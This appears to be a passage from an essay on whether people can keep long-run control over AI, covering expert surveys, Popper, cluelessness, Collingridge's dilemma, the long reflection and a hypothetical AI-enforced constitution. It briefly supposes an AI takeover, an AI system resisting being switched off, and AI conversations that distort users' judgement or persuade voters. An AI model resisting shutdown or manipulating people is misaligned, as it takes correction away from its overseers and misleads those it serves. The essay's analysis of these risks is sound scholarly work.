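The center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) surveyed 386 experts. Within ten years, 82% expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's key systems, and another 13% thought this would take 20 to 30 years. Once AI has that role, 56% expected it to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24% expected this for nearly half of them. Asked how well people would cope, 45% said humans would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all, while about half said they would be somewhat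 to very resilient.

The wording makes the 56% hard to interpret. A weather forecast influences when a farmer harvests, and a satnav guides a driver, but neither controls anyone. An expert who expects AI to advise people on nearly everything and decide nothing would give the same answer as one who expects AI to rule. The experts were also picturing different years, because each was thinking of whenever AI becomes much more advanced. The match with the 2022 figure is a coincidence, since the questions and respondents were different.

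Even the longest of these horizons is only a few decades. A person could reasonably expect humans to lose some control by 2035 and regain it by 2100, or to keep it until 2035 and lose it later, so none of the answers implies a view about the next thousand years.

### How accurate the experts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, about AI. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Half the expert panel expects faster progress than the median expert does, and half expects slower.

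It would be wrong to correct the 2022 split by simply moving some of the 44% to the other side. The institute and Elon University used different panels, and a benchmark measures what AI can do, not who makes decisions. Faster progress could even help people stay in control, if it gave them better tools for checking AI systems.

The finding matters more for the experts' reasons than for their totals. Some of the optimists Pew quotes based their view on the limits of AI. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought AI would always have a limited grasp of tone, nuance and priority, so people would not leave decisions about life and health wholly to it. Melissa Michelson, a political scientist at Menlo College, expected complex activities in 2035 still to need direct human input. If experts tend to underestimate AI, these arguments are the least reliable.

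Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology policy institute in Washington, argued instead that a company could not sell a decision-making system that failed to improve people's lives, because nobody would use it. His argument does not depend on AI being weak. However, Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with Claude more favourably than average when those conversations had the potential to distort their judgement, which counts against his argument.

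Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, expected new laws to require human oversight and the shutdown of systems that did not meet the standard. More capable AI would not make such laws impossible, and it might make voters more supportive of them. But legislators will have less time to pass them if progress is faster than experts expect.

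## How far the answers can be known in advance

A parliament that legislates early to keep people in charge of AI doesn't know what AI will be able to do or what later voters will want from it. Its members may be able to predict some of this. They can settle other questions by argument, such as what the law should mean by "human". They have to leave the rest for later people to decide, which also takes planning, because a careless law could remove options those people would have wanted.

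### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper concluded that no science of history can forecast revolutions the way astronomers forecast eclipses. An article on Mises Wire calls the key step his second premise, that we cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. The reasoning is that anyone who could now fully describe a discovery of the year 2100 would already have made it.

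People can still expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. *Unintended Consequences (2026)* models decision-makers who estimate how likely each action is to produce a surprise, and how well things would go afterwards, but cannot say what the surprise would be. A government could plan for AI in the same way, by keeping money and staff in reserve for problems nobody can describe yet. But past surprises are a poor guide to how large the next one will be.

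Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what would happen under stated conditions. Assadi's argument has roughly this form, since he claims that competition will probably decide the future if none of his three safeguards exists. People can know a conditional claim like this without forecasting anything, but they can't infer from it whether the condition will hold. The claim may also be wrong if someone later invents a safeguard not on his list. Assadi notes that choosing the future would take a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and he leaves open whether humanity could ever have it.

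Popper's first premise might not always hold. If a permanent government banned research, new knowledge would no longer disturb its plans, and history could become fairly predictable because later people would have lost the power to change it.

### Whether effects wash out

In the talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney asks what a well-educated person in the sixteenth century could have predicted about 2019. Long-run agency requires looking thousands of years ahead, not just five hundred. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) describes the worry that predictability may decline so quickly with time that an action's long-term effects "wash out" and its near-term effects matter most in deciding what to do.

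Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, tests this worry with two models and gets mixed results. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he assumes, partly for simplicity, that the risk of a later event cancelling an effect stays constant over time. In the simplest version, an effect with a yearly cancellation risk of r lasts 1/r years on average, so a risk of 0.1% a year gives an average of a thousand years.

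Uncertainty about r can matter more than the best guess. Suppose a reformer is 99% sure that r is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will make institutions so stable that r is one in ten million. The expected duration is then about 101,000 years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. If she puts that chance at 0.1% instead, the expected duration falls to about 11,000 years. Her decision could therefore depend on which probability she picks, and she has hardly any evidence for choosing between them.

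In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill answers the washing-out worry by arguing that some effects last. Many people who accept the worry already make an exception for human extinction, which is permanent, but he argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that human extinction left the region empty.

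So preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here, and to call it worthwhile we need some view about whether humans would do better than their replacements. The same is true of preventing an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build a civilization too. This is a good argument against anyone who tries to prevent a takeover while insisting that nobody can compare future civilizations, but it doesn't show that the comparison is possible.

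An effect can also last without anyone being able to direct it. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and said they therefore had to begin right. MacAskill suggests that the founders' liberal values could persist for an extremely long time if the United States builds superintelligence first and writes those values into institutions that AI enforces. Adams may prove right about how long the institutions last, but he could not have planned for AI to preserve them.

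### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman worried instead that even trivial acts have enormous effects nobody can foresee. In an example he gave in 2000, a bandit in southern Germany about a century before Christ spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and Hitler is one of her descendants. Lenman concluded that we are clueless about the overall results of what we do.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains why this applies to ordinary acts too. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different person is born, and everything that person does is partly a result of helping the old lady.

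The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the average size of the total is about √(2n/π). For 10,000 effects that is about 80 units, far more than the one unit of good from helping the old lady.

Greaves replies that the effects do cancel in expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help her does, so the two stories make no difference to the choice. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, by which we assign equal probability to possibilities that our evidence does not distinguish. The principle can lead to contradictions. If I know only that you are about to take a book from your shelf, the probability that it is red seems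 to be one in two if I list "red" and "not red", but one in ten if I list ten colours. Greaves grants this, but argues that some restricted version of the principle must be right, since everyone reasons this way about a coin toss.

In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller doubts that the effects are so large. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck does not make anyone more likely to draw it after a fair shuffle. If history contains enough truly random events, they may similarly erase an act's influence on the odds of later outcomes. The bandit's mercy may then have made Hitler's birth possible while hardly changing the odds that someone like him would come to power. This argument works only if some events are random in themselves and not just hard to predict, which Shiller says is unclear. If it does work, it would also limit long-run agency, because people cannot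 steer the future with acts whose effects soon disappear.

Greaves thinks the serious problem arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. A charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children's lives, which may increase the population, and people can reasonably consider that good or bad. The charity may also make citizens less likely to demand health care from their government. Such effects could outweigh the lives saved, and the arguments about them are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between these cases and the simple ones, and concludes that cluelessness is worse than she believes.

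AI policy is full of cases like the nets. A treaty to slow AI might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might give the lead to a country that cheats. Suppose the treaty is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it backfires, and the evidence fits any probability of success from 30% to 60%. Its expected value is then anywhere from −0.4 to +0.2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Greaves considers several rules for such cases:

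- A liberal rule forbids an option only if some other option is better on every probability in the range. It permits both signing and refusing.
- A restrictive rule forbids an option if another is better on any probability in the range. It permits neither.
- On the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether signing is permissible.

A government that followed any of these rules would still not know whether to sign. Trammell (2019) argues in *Simplifying cluelessness* that standard decision theory cannot handle such situations even if we describe them without ranges of probabilities.

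Rough odds can be enough for a decision. If the evidence put the treaty's chance of success between 55% and 70%, signing would be the better choice at every probability in that range. Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that we have good statistical reasons to think certain patterns of action tend to turn out better than others. Greaves points out that people face the same kind of problem when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most accept that the choice will be a little arbitrary.

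But people choosing a career can look at millions of earlier careers, while the arrival of AGI will have no precedent. Forecasters with good records could give some odds, but their records cover years, not millennia, and the median expert has apparently been underestimating AI.

### Defining human nature before the technology exists

Much of the argument about human nature doesn't depend on predicting the future. A new invention won't change whether "most humans do this" implies "humans should do this". People can also already define humans by descent, and that definition would apply just as well in the year 10,000. But nobody can tell whether people will still care about the distinction then.

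The definition of death shows how technology can change which distinctions a definition needs to make. For most of history, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to say which of them determined death. Mechanical ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead, partly because surgeons needed organs for transplants. A doctor in 1900 could have written a careful definition of death without noticing that it didn't settle such cases.

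The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra studies what he calls techno-moral change, in which technology alters the moral ideas people use to judge it. The contraceptive pill, for example, made sex much less likely to lead to pregnancy, which weakened one of the old reasons for disapproving of sex outside marriage. People who judged the pill only by the morality of 1950 would have missed part of its effect.

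The criteria for being human could stop coinciding, as the criteria for death did. Descent, a living body, memories and a human upbringing nearly always go together now, but a brain emulation would have the memories without the body. We can list these traits today and say which we would choose to define "human", but people in the future will know which ones mattered in practice.

But people in the future will not necessarily judge better. A population would approve of a dictator if he had designed it to like him, and also if it had changed its mind about him for good reasons, so its approval alone would not show which had happened. Argument can help here, because we can say in advance that we would trust changes that came from open debate but not changes made by secretly rewriting people's preferences.

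In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who can become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. But the change has altered what they care about, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that the life would satisfy the person's current preferences. Paul argues that some real choices, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure. People cannot imagine what the experience will be like for them, and it may change the preferences they would use to judge it.

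Other people's satisfaction after making the choice is useful evidence, but Paul objects that someone who relied on it alone would be setting aside their own view of the life they want. She suggests choosing based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like.

Becoming an emulation would be an extreme case, because an emulation with no experiences might still report that it was delighted. Paul's argument is a problem for accounts like Aristotle's, in which human nature includes a standard for a good human life, because nobody can yet judge from the inside whether an emulation's life would meet that standard. The argument does not stop anyone from defining humans by descent.

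### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting until we know more can make it harder to act on what we learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time they see them, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission worried about the dust that cars threw up from unsurfaced roads. Smog and traffic jams became obvious much later, when millions of people already lived in places they could hardly leave without a car.

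The dilemma has exceptions. Some physicists warned of a nuclear arms race before anyone had used an atomic bomb, and countries phased out most CFCs after decades of use because industry could find substitutes. But it probably fits AI quite well, since a company that has replaced its staff with AI cannot quickly hire them back.

Collingridge's advice was to stop relying on forecasts and to prefer decisions that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be mistaken. Suppose one AI system is worth 100 to a hospital, but has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost 200 and that nobody could repair. Another is worth only 90, and if it has the flaw, staff can fix it for 20. The expected values are

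100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60

90 − 0.2 × 20 = 86

The correctable system is the better choice if the chance of a flaw is above about 5.6%. The hospital can decide with only a rough estimate of that chance, without knowing what the flaw would be. The advice fails if the flaw prevents correction, for example because the system resists being switched off or because the doctors who could replace it have lost their skills.

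### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill would apply similar caution to civilization as a whole. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there. It would then enter a "long reflection", in which people work out what they really want before doing anything irreversible. They would try to achieve humanity's full potential only after that. Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has said it could take perhaps a million years.

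Ord would postpone choices such as whether to genetically improve human biology and whether to let people adopt radically new biological forms. So a long reflection would leave open the future of both human nature and civilization. People would keep roughly their present nature while they discussed whether to change it.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Nobody decided to make cities depend on cars, for example. To prevent all such change, a government would have to interfere in daily life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war. Hanson adds that people would get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

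How long the reflection lasts depends heavily on the rule for ending it. Suppose there are 20 blocs, and each is independently 90% likely to favour moving on when the question comes up. If all 20 have to agree, the chance that they move on is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If instead any bloc can end the reflection alone, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, it will last only five or six years on average. A rule between these two would work better, but the blocs would have to agree on it and enforce it before they began to reflect.

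Ord anticipates part of Hanson's objection. He doubts that the world needs a single government, and would prefer the fewest binding rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Their positions are compatible if the reflection covers only a short list of drastic decisions, such as settling other star systems. But the rest of society would keep changing in the meantime, so the people who finally decided might have values that Ord would not recognize.

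Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in isolation, and asks why a society that could cooperate on philosophy for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. A reader of Hanson's post worries that the ideas that spread best would win, whether or not they were right. Beliefs would then compete as armies do in Assadi's account.

### A constitution for AI written now

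Suppose that governments agreed today on a binding constitution, and that powerful AI systems would enforce it. It might contain these articles:

- AI systems must shut down when a court or parliament lawfully orders it.
- "Human" means anyone descended by birth from people now alive, or one of those people.
- Only humans may vote or serve as judges.
- Voters can amend any article by a two-thirds majority in two votes held ten years apart.

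The drafters could settle the article on shutdown now, because the case for it does not depend on predicting whether AI will be trustworthy. The article will rarely do much harm if AI is trustworthy, and people will badly need it if AI is not. The drafters can also work out without a forecast that a right to amend the constitution is worthless if the AI enforcing it can ignore amendments.

They have much less reason to make the definition of "human" permanent. The definition is clear and easy to apply, but it would deny the vote to every emulation, and nobody yet knows whether emulations would have experiences. The ban on AI judges should stay revisable too, since AI might one day judge cases more fairly than people do.

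The drafters could make these articles permanent by accident. This could happen if copies of the original AI kept checking its successors, which MacAskill compares to the Supreme Court being able to ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Those copies would understand "human" as people do today. If later voters could not retrain them, the copies might still apply the old meaning in every judgement, even after an amendment changed the text.

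The amendment rule also constrains later decisions, because it determines who makes them. If only humans can vote, emulations will need the approval of two thirds of humans to gain any rights. If emulations can vote as well, a company in a world of 10 billion human voters could run 20 billion copies of one loyal employee and have exactly two thirds of the vote. The drafters could give each group of copies a single vote, but they would have to decide now how different two copies must become before they count as separate people.

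The ten-year gap between votes also involves a choice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI fades with time, so a second vote would help protect the constitution against a single campaign. It would not help against a continuous campaign, and the wait would force people to live with a dangerous mistake for ten years.

Another question is whether voters can amend the amendment rule. If they can, one generation could abolish voting and take the choice away from every later one, but if they cannot, people who discover a better way to make decisions will never be able to adopt it. Germany's 1949 constitution takes a middle course by allowing most of its provisions to be amended but barring any amendment that affects the principle that human dignity is inviolable. Later judges must still decide what dignity requires, and may one day have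 to decide who is human.

MacAskill's concern with persistent values extends to those that include a procedure for their own revision. A permanent amendment rule would be one such procedure. Its drafters could keep it very short, guaranteeing only that there will always be another vote, but they would still have to say who can vote.
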